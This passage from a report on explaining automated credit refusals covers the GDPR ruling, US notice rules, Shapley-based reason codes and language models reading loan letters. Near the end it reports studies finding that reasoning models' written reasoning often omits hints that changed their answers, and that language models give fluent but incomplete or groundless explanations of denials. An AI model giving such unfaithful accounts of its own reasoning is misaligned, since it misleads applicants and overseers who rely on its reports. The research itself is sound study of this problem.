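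The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula, however accurate, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right to an explanation is to help people use their GDPR rights to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. They can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

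The explanation must at least let the person understand which of their personal data the system used. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. The Court also suggested that it might be enough in a case like this to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but it left that judgment to the Austrian court.

In the running example, such an explanation could be "we would have approved your application if you had had no missed payments, or if your debt ratio had been 20%". Either change would lower the denial score from 8 to the pass mark of 5. Unlike a list of principal reasons, this statement doesn't depend on a comparison group, so the lender doesn't have to choose between all applicants and those who barely passed. The lender can produce it by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. But many different changes could reverse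 a refusal, and the judgment gives no rule for choosing which ones to mention.

The words "actually applied" mean that the person has a right to an explanation that is faithful to the real assessment. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had described, the company would have to explain how it arrived at the real one. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it set no test of its own for checking whether an explanation is true.

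Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. In such cases, the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a decision on the facts of each case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation when a decision about them relies on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right is not limited to solely automated decisions, so it could apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Its wording combines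 requirements close to Colorado's and to the US duty to give reasons, although "main elements" is vaguer than "specific reasons". The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the EU decided to delay the Act's main rules for high-risk systems.

### No numerical standard

The table compares four of these duties and gives wording that might fit the running example. The FCRA wording is for a case where the lender also used a credit score that high card balances and late payments had lowered.

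| Law | Who explains, and to whom | When | What the explanation covers | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | Notice within 30 days of a complete application | The principal reasons for the decision | "Debt-to-income ratio; missed payments" |
| FCRA | Anyone who used a credit score in an adverse action, to the person concerned | With the notice of the action | The key factors that lowered the credit score, in order | "1. Card balances 2. Late payments" |
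| Colorado's act | The company that used the tool, to the person concerned | Within 30 days of the decision | The decision and the tool's role | "An automated score was the main basis for refusing your loan" |
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the data, to a person who asks | Normally within one month | How the system used the person's data | "We would have approved you with no missed payments" |

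US credit laws are the most specific about factors, since a lender must name them individually. But a notice that names the right factors can still leave the applicant unsure what to change. A GDPR explanation can be much more useful for working that out, although the Court did not list what every explanation must include. Colorado's statute requires the least detail about the individual application, but the most about which tool the company used and who made it.

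None of these laws sets a numerical standard for accuracy or stability. A lender does not have to keep the error in its scores below a certain level, make a minimum number of queries, or show that repeated runs give the same reasons. The numbers in these laws cover other matters, such as the lender's deadline and how many factors it should list.

The deadlines leave a fair amount of time for computation. Even the six days of queries needed for exact scores on a 20-sentence letter would fit within 30 days. A lender that uses a rough estimate will usually do so to save money, and the comments on Regulation B contain no exception for explanations that are expensive to compute.

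Suppose a lender runs its explanation software twice on the same refusal and gets two different lists of four reasons. No rule states how much the lists may differ. But if a factor that appears only on the second list was a principal reason, a notice based on the first would break the rule against omitting one. The lender can't use the software's usual error rate to rule this out, and the applicant, who sees only one list, has no way of knowing there was another.

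## How do lenders turn attributions into stated reasons?

An attribution of a credit decision can contain hundreds of scores, each for a variable such as "number of accounts 30 days past due in the last 12 months", but a notice has room for about four plain phrases. To turn the scores into reasons, a lender has to combine variables into factors, choose whom to compare the applicant with, and rank the results. Each step can change the stated reasons, even if every score is exact.

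### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure that they developed at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. It has four steps:

1. Group variables that measure much the same thing into factors.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
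3. Compute each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, with the approved applicant's file as the only reference.
4. Report the factors with the largest scores.

The third step produces "baseline Shapley" values. It takes $2^K$ runs of the model for *K* factors, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 factors.

If two factors interact through a product, $b\,x_1x_2$, the procedure has a simple formula for dividing the effect. Let *D* mark the refused applicant's values and *A* the approved reference's. The first factor's share is

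$$b\,(x_1^D-x_1^A)\,\frac{x_2^D+x_2^A}{2}$$

so the change in one factor is multiplied by the average of the other factor's two values. Suppose *b* is 1, the refused applicant has values of 3 and 5, and the reference has 1 and 4. The product rises by 11, from 4 to 15. The first factor gets 2 × 4.5 = 9 of this and the second gets 1 × 2 = 2.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on a neural network trained on simulated credit card customers. They grouped its ten variables into five factors, which cut the number of runs from 1,024 to 32. Their model estimated an 86% chance of default for one refused applicant and 1.6% for the reference. The scores below divide up the difference in log-odds, about 5.91.

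| Factor | Scores of its variables | Sum of those scores | Score as a single unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.850, 1.712, 0.984 | 4.546 | 4.476 |
| Length of credit history | 1.565 | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of available credit in use | −0.001, −0.024 | −0.025 | −0.018 |
| Balances | 0.028, −0.201 | −0.173 | −0.328 |

Without grouping, three of the four highest-scoring variables would describe late payments. Grouping leaves the applicant with only two adverse factors, which a notice could state as "late payments; length of credit history".

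Nair and colleagues also group variables to avoid unrealistic credit files, such as one with a large amount past due but no late accounts. Unlikely combinations of different factors can still occur.

### Grouping before or after scoring

According to *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart computes a SHAP value for every variable, then adds up the values within predefined groups and ranks the groups. For example, a group named "Recent Inquiries" might combine the total number of credit inquiries on file, the number from the last six months, and the number of days in the last 30 with at least one inquiry.

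Upstart then checks whether the wording fits the applicant. A direction score compares the applicant's data with a statement such as "balances too high", and the software can choose a different statement if low balances were the problem. If the applicant gave no information about savings, Upstart reports that this information was missing instead of implying that the savings were too small. Upstart also planned to use software to group variables by meaning and a language model to draft the messages, with a person reviewing each new message before use.

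The most common approach appears to be scoring each feature and then adding up the scores within a group, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, wrote this guidance with a working group of banks. It considers the sums valid because Shapley values are additive. But Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that such a sum generally differs from the score the group would get as a single unit.

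Both statements are correct. In the Wells Fargo example, the two approaches agree on the main reasons, although the score for balances nearly doubles in size.

Scoring the group directly makes more sense when its variables are linked by arithmetic. Credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, is the balance divided by the limit. If software replaces the utilisation but keeps the balance and limit, it creates a file that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat all three as one block. But a high score for the block doesn't show whether the utilisation was too high, the balance too large or the limit too low, so the lender still has to work out which reason to give.

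### How broad should a factor be?

In an example from FinRegLab, a refused applicant has eight adverse variables, four of which record late credit card payments. Without grouping, those four would fill the notice. The table compares that ungrouped list with FinRegLab's grouping and two other ways to group the same scores.

| Grouping | Reasons on a four-reason notice |
|---|---|
| None | Late on bank cards, last 30 days (0.20); late on store cards, last 30 days (0.20); late on bank cards, last 90 days (0.15); late on store cards, last 90 days (0.15) |
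| Late payments split by type of card | Late on bank cards (0.35); late on store cards (0.35); utilisation (0.20); *either* unsecured balances *or* a recent bankruptcy (0.10 each) |
| FinRegLab's groups | Late on credit cards (0.70); utilisation (0.20); unsecured balances (0.10); recent bankruptcy (0.10) |
| Very broad | Credit history (0.80); debts (0.30) |

If the lender splits late payments by type of card, two factors tie for fourth place, and sampling noise could decide whether the notice mentions the bankruptcy. With FinRegLab's grouping, both factors fit on the notice. The scores are the same in every row, so a lender could keep a factor off the notice just by dividing another factor more finely.

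Broad factors are also likely to be more stable. The four late-payment variables overlap, so retraining the model may shift attribution from one to another while their total barely changes. Some nonbank lenders' models use thousands of variables, which can spread the effect of late payments over dozens of them. A single variable from such a model may be precise, but its rank may change each time the model is retrained, and the applicant may not understand its name. FinRegLab says researchers are still studying how much grouping variables makes explanations more consistent.

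"Credit history" would probably be the most stable reason, but it is also the least useful because it could refer to late payments, a bankruptcy or a short record. An applicant would not know which entry to check. FinRegLab suggests that examiners may well find that a notice breaks the rules if the recipient would struggle to tell from the reason whether an error had occurred.

More detail isn't always better for the applicant. A reason such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" makes an error easy to spot, but it may also lead someone to pay the mortgage first and fall behind on other debts, which would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts".

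FinRegLab recommends that lenders start by grouping variables derived from the same source, such as the average, minimum and maximum card balance. Some lenders then look for correlated variables, but correlation alone does not justify a group. Income and debt may be correlated, for instance, but an applicant would have to correct errors in them in different places. Lenders can also write down in advance how much detail helps applicants, and group variables accordingly.

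A factor can also count against applicants when it is either too high or too low. Models often rate people who use very little credit as riskier than those who use a moderate amount. "Credit usage too high" would then be false for some refused applicants, even if credit usage was a principal reason. The lender can use neutral wording (which the law allows), create separate variables for high and low usage, or force the model to always treat higher usage as worse. The last option might make the model's predictions less accurate.

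### A borderline applicant or a strong one?

In the running example, the denial score is the number of missed payments plus a tenth of the debt ratio. The refused applicant scores 3 + 5 = 8, and the pass mark is 5. The lender would approve both reference applicants below.

| Reference | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Denial score | Gap from missed payments | Gap from debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
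| Borderline applicant | 1 | 40% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong applicant | 0 | 10% | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Missed payments rank first when the applicant is compared with the borderline applicant, but debt ranks first when the comparison is with the strong one. The strong applicant's debt ratio is far below what the lender requires, so most of the difference that debt makes in that comparison is unrelated to why the application failed.

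The same problem affects the Wells Fargo illustration. Its reference applicant has a 1.6% chance of default, but the lender in the example approves anyone with a chance of up to 25%. One refused applicant had a 29.4% chance. The attribution divides up the gap of 3.24 in log-odds between these two applicants, yet only 0.22 of that separates the refused applicant from the approval threshold. The other 93% is the difference between the reference applicant and someone who barely qualifies.

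Nair and colleagues' method works with any approved reference, and they discuss several. One is the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. This shows the smallest change needed, but it differs for each applicant and may be hard to explain to many customers. The lender could also limit the search to changes in the variables that the applicant can most easily improve.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and is supposed to help people see where they fell short. One of the two methods in the official comments on Regulation B also uses applicants who barely passed. FinRegLab reports that in practice many lenders use approved applicants and some use everyone who applied. Others compare each factor with the best score the model allows, so that they don't have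 to change the reference whenever they move the threshold. The drawback is that this is the most extreme form of comparison with strong applicants.

A lender that uses borderline applicants for comparison must still decide which ones. Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo researchers, and Burakov tested this choice on simulated credit records. Their model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and they compared each refused applicant with 50 people just inside the threshold. They chose the 50 either at random or by similarity to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees sorted both into the same final group.

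In this simulation, using different borderline applicants as references changed the main factor for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, while keeping the references the same, changed it for only about 7%. The choice of references therefore mattered far more than errors in the model.

One applicant's explanation changed unusually sharply. This person had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards.

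| | Random borderline applicants | Similar borderline applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a late account | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Score for late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Score for revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |

The similar applicants all had late accounts too, so late payments explained less of the difference and card use explained more. This comparison may help someone who wants to know how people with a comparable record got approved, but it understates a serious problem, just as comparing someone with people of the same age hides the effect of age. The random sample seems safer for a notice that must not omit a principal reason. It is also closer to the official method, which averages over borderline applicants without matching them to the person refused.

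### Factors that matter only together

Baseline Shapley values divide the joint effect of two factors equally between them, so both may be left off the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four adverse factors. A short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The first two factors are therefore credited with 2 each, less than either of the others.

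| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Improvement from correcting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more, because it would remove their entire joint effect. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

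Leave-one-out, which ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, would fix this case but miss redundant factors. If the model instead added a total of 4 points for either or both of a short history and high utilisation, and this applicant had both, each factor would score 0 and be left off the notice. The baseline Shapley values would still be 2 and 2, so they are the same whether the applicant needs to fix one factor or both.

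Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule to replace the Shapley ranking. Dividing a joint effect between factors, as the ranking does, avoids counting it twice. But the law requires principal reasons, not shares of a total, and lenders that use the ranking should explain why those shares should determine which reasons an applicant is given. A lender with only these four factors could list them all. The problem is harder to avoid with 30 factors, although scoring strongly interacting factors as a pair would help. Short history and high utilisation would then score 4 together and rank first.

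### Testing the reasons

A lender can check its stated reasons by changing the factors they name and rerunning the model. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to evaluate tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools on a range of credit models. One test changed the variables a tool had identified and measured how far, and in which direction, the applicant's credit score moved.

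Some tools, including many based on SHAP, reliably found variables that mattered to the model's prediction for an individual, while others did not. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) adds that no technique or tool was best at every regulatory task, so a lender has to match the tool to its model and purpose. A good result in these tests shows that changing the named variables affects the score, but not that the tool ranked them correctly or chose a suitable reference. Other measures of faithfulness might favour different tools.

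FinRegLab's 2026 guidance adapts the test for grouped reasons:

1. Take a refused applicant and one of their stated reasons.
2. Replace every variable behind that reason with the values of a randomly chosen applicant from among the best.
3. Run the model again, and check that the predicted risk falls and the reason drops down the list.
4. Repeat with other good applicants and average the results.

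The fall in risk is more informative than the reason's drop down the list. A reason will usually drop even if the ranking was poor, because a factor that matches the reference gets a baseline Shapley value of zero in any model. Using the best applicants also brings back the strong-reference problem, since replacing a factor with an excellent value may improve the score far more than the applicant needed.

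The guidance also suggests running the test on factors left off the notice, to see whether changing any of them would have helped more. This would expose the omission in Shanklin and colleagues' example, because correcting the utilisation lowers the log-odds by 4, while correcting late payments lowers them by only 3. It would miss the either-or case, because it changes one factor at a time. Lenders could catch some of those cases by also testing pairs of factors.

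### What a factor says about default

Credit analysts have long used "weight of evidence" to measure how strongly a characteristic is associated with default, by comparing how common it is among people who defaulted and people who did not. Someone using 85% of their available credit gets the same weight of evidence for that usage whether they have a fifteen-year record with no late payments or a two-year record full of them.

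Sudjianto and Burakov study a version that takes the rest of the applicant's file into account. The conditional weight of evidence for factor *j* is

$$W_j=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid\text{whole file})-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid\text{file without }j)$$

where logit converts a probability to log-odds. Suppose 10% of people with the same file, apart from their card use, would default. If learning the applicant's card use raises the risk to 20%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, or by a factor of 2.25. The conditional weight of evidence is log 2.25 ≈ 0.81.

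The two measures can differ widely. For simulated applicants with long credit histories and utilisation below 20%, the ordinary weight of evidence averaged −1.71, but the conditional version averaged −0.49. Low utilisation suggests that a person is not under financial stress, but their payment record and credit inquiries already show much of this.

Sudjianto and Burakov say explicitly that this measure is not an adverse action reason. It describes what a factor reveals about default, not why the lender's model gave the applicant a worse score than someone it approved. If a file records the same late payment in two places, each entry has a conditional weight of zero, because the other already supplies the information. A notice based on these weights could therefore leave out the late payment.

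A Shapley value solves that problem by averaging over all the orders in which the factors could become known, but it can credit a factor that had no effect on the decision. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of instalment debt from their simulated formula for default, instalment debt's average score among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. It still got credit because people under financial stress tend to have more of it outstanding. A notice based on these scores could therefore cite instalment debt as a reason for refusal.

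The weights are also hard to estimate when they are small. The better of the two main estimation methods had a typical error of 0.17 for revolving credit, where the true values had a standard deviation of 0.51. For instalment debt, the error was 0.09 and the standard deviation only 0.10. The measure is better suited to an analyst trying to understand an applicant's risk than to a lender choosing what to write in a notice.

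### Can the applicant use the reasons?

A notice can name the right factors and still give poor guidance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that principal reasons rely on assumptions about people's lives that a lender usually can't verify, and that so do "counterfactual" explanations, which tell applicants what change would have led to approval.

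One assumption is that people can change factors one at a time. Suppose the notice cites income, and the applicant finds a better-paid job. The new job resets their length of employment, which the model may also score, so the lender could refuse them again. If the notice did not mention length of employment, the applicant had no warning of this. Waiting for a raise in the old job would have improved both factors.

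The ranking also depends on how the lender compares factors measured in different units. Barocas and colleagues imagine that one lender's data equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income, while another's equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different reasons, and neither conversion would reflect how hard it is for that person to earn more or stay in a job. Shapley values partly address this problem by putting every factor on the scale of the model's score. But they still depend on how far the applicant is from the reference, and they do not measure how much effort a change would take the applicant.

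Reasons can also become outdated or mislead someone who acts on them. The lender may retrain its model while the applicant is paying off debts. If the model scores two to four years in a job higher than either less or more, "length of employment" doesn't show whether the applicant's time in the job was too short or too long. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a loan may not realise that they will qualify only for one with a high interest rate.

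Barocas and colleagues do not conclude that counterfactuals should replace principal reasons. Advice about the easiest change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. Principal reasons better show what counted against the applicant, which matters more for detecting discrimination.

They are most concerned about the power that partial explanations give to lenders. The lender chooses which factors to mention and can do so in its own interest. It could tailor the explanation to the applicant's circumstances, but only by collecting more private information. It could also offer many alternative explanations or let people experiment with their own data, but enough explanations or experiments would reveal the model, and lenders that want to keep it secret are unlikely to provide that many.

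### Would a simpler model be better?

Some researchers think lenders should avoid much of this difficulty by using models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that a separate explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that complex models are necessarily more accurate, especially on tables of meaningful variables like those in credit files.

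Her first argument applies most clearly to explanations that replace the complex model with a simpler imitation. Some lenders once trained a linear model to copy a machine learning model's predictions and then explained the copy. FinRegLab now says lenders should not use such methods for notices. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB also warned that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*).

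Shapley methods answer much of Rudin's objection, because they query the lender's actual model and their exact scores add up to a real difference in its output. But in the example with short history and high utilisation, two models give those factors the same scores even though they respond differently to a correction. The exact scores therefore do not show how the model would respond to a correction, which is what the applicant most needs to know.

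Lenders and their suppliers also have commercial reasons to favor either complex or interpretable models. Zest AI, which sells machine learning models to lenders, dismisses "so-called 'interpretable' models" in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) as an idea that established companies promote to sway the industry. It says its own experiment confirmed that its explanations are accurate, but this is weaker evidence than an independent test because Zest AI's products depend on lenders accepting complex models. By contrast, O'Shaughnessy observes that the rules on notices may already lead cautious lenders to prefer interpretable models.

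How much accuracy a lender would lose is uncertain. Nair and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one they constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. On 5,000 simulated customers held back for testing, the constrained network had a 79.7% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, compared with 78.7% for the ordinary one. The constraint did not reduce accuracy in this case, and may have helped by preventing the network from learning accidental patterns.

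This single comparison used simulated data, and the constrained network is still too complex to read, so the result can't show whether a points table would do as well. FinRegLab warned in 2026 that similar constraints could reduce accuracy where both very low and very high values are risky. In 2023 it called for more research on the trade-off between constraining a model in advance and explaining a complex one afterwards.

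Nair and colleagues want risk to change smoothly as well as in a sensible direction, which rules out the decision trees that many lenders use. A tree might treat everyone with a debt ratio of up to 40% alike and add 2 points for anyone above that, so a ratio of 40.1% is penalised as heavily as one of 60%. They argue that no lender could justify this to an applicant, though they accept that the jumps may be small in an ensemble of many trees. The same objection applies to traditional points tables that put applicants into bands, even though these tables are easy to read.

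If a model added up a separate score for each factor, the lender could calculate exact contributions without sampling and would have no joint effects to divide. The lender would still have to choose how broad the factors should be and whom to compare the applicant with. Even in the running example, which has only two terms, the main reason changes from missed payments to debt when a strong applicant replaces a borderline one as the reference.

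## What counts as a reason when a language model reads the application?

A points table comes with a list of factors, but a letter doesn't. If a language model reads an applicant's letter and the lender then refuses the loan, someone has to work out what in the letter was the reason.

### How common is this?

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in May 2025 that most AI in financial services was machine learning that makes predictions or automates processes. In lending, these models analyse credit reports, financial statements and transaction histories. Financial institutions used generative AI in fewer cases, mostly to make staff more productive. Representatives of the institutions said they were more cautious where explainability matters. GAO's interviews don't represent the whole industry, and much has changed since then.

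FinRegLab's April 2026 guidance still describes large banks as using scoring models for underwriting. These models use credit bureau records and sometimes newer sources such as bank account data.

Later reports suggest a wider role. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that banks now let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a new transformer-based model that the lender Affirm uses at US checkouts. Transformers are the type of neural network behind language models, but they can also process sequences of payments, so a lender that uses one isn't necessarily reading text.

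Language models also write explanations of decisions they didn't make. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes this as increasingly common where fixed rules decide the outcome, such as in food assistance, public housing and student aid. Software that reads résumés raises a similar problem in hiring, which Colorado's act will also cover.

None of these accounts describes a lender that refuses consumers because of how a language model read their letters, so that case is still hypothetical. But the loan memo is already in use, and it causes a problem. When a person makes the decision, the CFPB's comments tie the reasons to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If a memo mentions a borrower's missed payments but leaves out that the borrower has since paid them, an officer who reads only the memo never reviews the repayment. "Missed payments"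 would then be an accurate reason, and the borrower would have no way of learning that the software had left out the repayment.

### Scored, reviewed, or neither?

A language model that assesses a letter doesn't fit neatly into the US credit rules. It has no list of factors "actually scored", and it processes every token, including punctuation. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgmental. A chatbot asked for its opinion of a letter might therefore count as judgmental, but the comment on judgmental systems refers to a "person making the decision". The general duty to give accurate reasons applies whether or not the chatbot counts as judgmental.

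No regulator or court appears to have said what a factor is when a model reads free text. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reported in July that the CFPB considers lenders bound by their disclosure duties even when they use machine learning models. If that report is accurate, lenders have a more recent statement than the withdrawn circulars. But it doesn't settle whether a reason drawn from a letter should be a word, a sentence or something else.

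The closest scholarly work is Shanklin and colleagues' study of credit notices. It concerns variables in a credit file, but its method of judging an explanation by its purpose also applies here. If a notice should help applicants correct errors and see where they fell short, the best unit of explanation for a letter is one they can check and act on.

### One letter, four units

Suppose a lender approves applicants with high credit scores, refuses those with low ones, and has a language model read the letters of everyone in between. The model returns a probability of default, and the lender can read that number directly, so the same letter always gets the same result. One applicant writes in September:

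> I would like to borrow $8,000 to repair my van. I missed two card payments in March, after the warehouse cut my hours. I have been driving for a courier firm since May, and I earn more than I did before. I have since made up the missed payments.

The model rates the applicant too risky. The lender could score four kinds of unit:

| Unit | Number in the letter | Queries for exact scores | Specific? | Stable? | Usable by the applicant? |
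|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | About 60 | About 10<sup>18</sup> | Too narrow to name a factor | Only estimates are possible, and they vary | Rarely |
| Phrase | 10 | 1,024 | Often | Yes, for a fixed way of splitting | Sometimes |
| Sentence | 4 | 16 | No, some contain several facts | Yes | Shows which passage to look at |
| Fact | 7 | Up to 128 | Yes | Depends on who lists the facts and rewrites the letter | Usually |

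Computing exact scores for the tokens would take about 18 billion years at half a second per query. The lender could estimate the scores, but deleting a word such as "missed" leaves broken English ("I two card payments in March"). The lender also can't put a high score for "May" in a notice.

Scoring by phrase takes about nine minutes and can isolate "since May" from the rest of its sentence, but it works poorly when the letter repeats information. If the analyst deletes "I missed two card payments", the end of the letter still mentions the missed payments, so the score may be split between the two mentions. A different parser might also produce eight or twelve phrases, with different scores.

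Explaining the decision sentence by sentence takes sixteen queries, which run in eight seconds. But the third sentence combines a new job, which may count against the applicant, with higher pay, which should count in their favour. If a notice quoted this sentence, the applicant would not know whether the problem was the work, how recently it began or the pay.

An explanation can treat each fact in the letter as a unit: the loan's amount, its purpose, the missed payments, the cut in hours, the job begun in May, the higher pay and the repayment. Naudot and colleagues' version of the Shapley value for language models accepts tokens, sentences or concepts as units, so it can be applied to facts. Facts are also the closest match to the CFPB's examples of reasons, such as "length of residence".

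Removing a fact is harder than deleting a sentence. To remove the missed payments, an analyst has to change the second sentence to "The warehouse cut my hours in March" and drop the last sentence. Two people may word the new versions differently, and the wording may affect the model's score. A lender that uses a language model to do the rewriting should save the versions, or it won't be able to reproduce its scores.

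Some facts also depend on others. In 32 of the 128 combinations, the applicant has made up payments that they never missed. Merging the two facts into "missed payments, since made up" avoids this, but their effects may cancel out. It is better to count only the orders in which the missed payments are added before the repayment. If the missed payments add 3 points to the denial score and making them up removes 2, the two facts then score +3 and −2, and the lender can see that the missed payments counted against the applicant.

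The lender still has to choose a reference. In a credit file, the natural replacement for two missed payments is zero. In a letter, the lender could either delete the mention of missed payments or replace it with a statement that there were none. The model may rate the applicant as safer when the letter includes that statement, in which case the missed payments would get a higher score with that version as the reference.

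### A fact is not yet a factor

If the courier job raises the predicted risk, the cause may be the short time in the job or courier work itself. "Length of employment" would be an accurate reason only in the first case. The CFPB's withdrawn example about profession and projected income raised the same problem.

An attribution of the whole fact can't separate these explanations, but two more queries might. The lender can change "since May" to "for six years" and, in a separate version, change "a courier firm" to "a hospital". If the first change lowers the risk and the second doesn't, length of employment is the better description. Even a perfect search of the letter would not find that factor, because the model has to work it out from "since May" and the date of the application.

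The model's prediction could also depend on spelling, tone or dialect, which aren't stated facts and so wouldn't appear in a list of seven facts. To test for them, the lender can have the letter rewritten in several styles with the facts unchanged. If correcting the spelling cuts the predicted risk of default from 30% to 20%, spelling affected the decision. The comments forbid omitting a principal reason just because it looks odd, so the notice might have to list spelling, and most lenders would presumably prefer to stop using the model.

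### Asking the model for its reasons

A lender could instead ask the language model why it rated the applicant as risky. This takes at most one more query and produces a fluent answer, but the answer is useful only if it describes what drove the rating.

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Both models are old by late 2026, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from assessing loan applications. But if an applicant's address changed a decision in the same way, an explanation that mentioned only missed payments would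 seem just as plausible.

AlMarri and colleagues' experiment on loan repayment is closer to lending. The models' own accounts of which variables mattered differed from their SHAP scores. Some of the difference may be noise, because the researchers estimated those scores from only four orders.

Lenders can also let another model decide, compute an attribution, and have a language model put it into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) gives an example where Claude Sonnet 4.6 explains a refusal from the German Credit dataset. The explanation names the length of the loan as the main reason, since the applicant asked for 48 months and approved applicants averaged about 18. It matches the SHAP scores in value, sign and rank, so it is faithful to them, including any errors they contain. It adds that longer loans significantly increase the perceived risk of default, a general claim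 that one applicant's scores can't establish.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* rates that text as fully faithful, but a language model can write just as fluently when it gets the reasons wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that this is the real danger, because a fluent but groundless explanation of a credit decision is more persuasive than the correct one.

### A true reason that doesn't help

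In Arunkumar's experiment, 20 language models had to explain denials they were given, an easier task than explaining their own decisions. Each model received the request, the written rules and the decision. In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a home they could live in. Either fact alone disqualified them, but Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

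Arunkumar counts an explanation as valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. The change can't alter what the applicant is asking for, so switching to a different kind of student aid doesn't count. When several independent rules each bar the applicant, a valid explanation must cite at least one fact from every rule. In six of the seven rule systems, a single correct reason almost never met this test when more than one reason applied.

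| Models | Valid explanations when several reasons applied |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models | 92% to 99% |

Even the frontier models averaged only 84% when four or more reasons applied. Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%.

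These percentages come from a lenient test, because an explanation can be valid without saying which change would work. Arunkumar also had three of the smaller models tell people exactly what to change, then made those changes. The request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the problem. This check scored 0.49 at separating valid from invalid explanations, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models did little better when asked to judge whether the reasons were correct, and they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. When they were asked whether changing the named facts would get the request approved, the best judge scored 0.97. A lender that audits its notices with a language model should therefore ask it that second question, unless the lender can test the answer directly by rerunning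 the decision.

US credit law doesn't require lenders to give applicants advice that works. But if either of two rules would have been enough to reject the applicant, it is hard to see how a lender could call only one of them a principal reason.

The experiment can't show whether a model explains its own decisions faithfully, because every decision came from exact rules and most prompts included them. When Arunkumar withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, its rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A model that judges a letter without written rules also has none to consult when it explains its decision, so the frontier models' high scores may not apply to it, though its explanations might not be as poor as Gemma's.

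### Extracting the facts first

The lender could instead use the language model only to fill in a form from the letter, then score the form with a simple points table. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 point, making up the payments subtracts 1, and less than a year in the current job adds 2. The lender refuses anyone with more than 3 points. For the letter above, the total is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so the applicant gets the loan.

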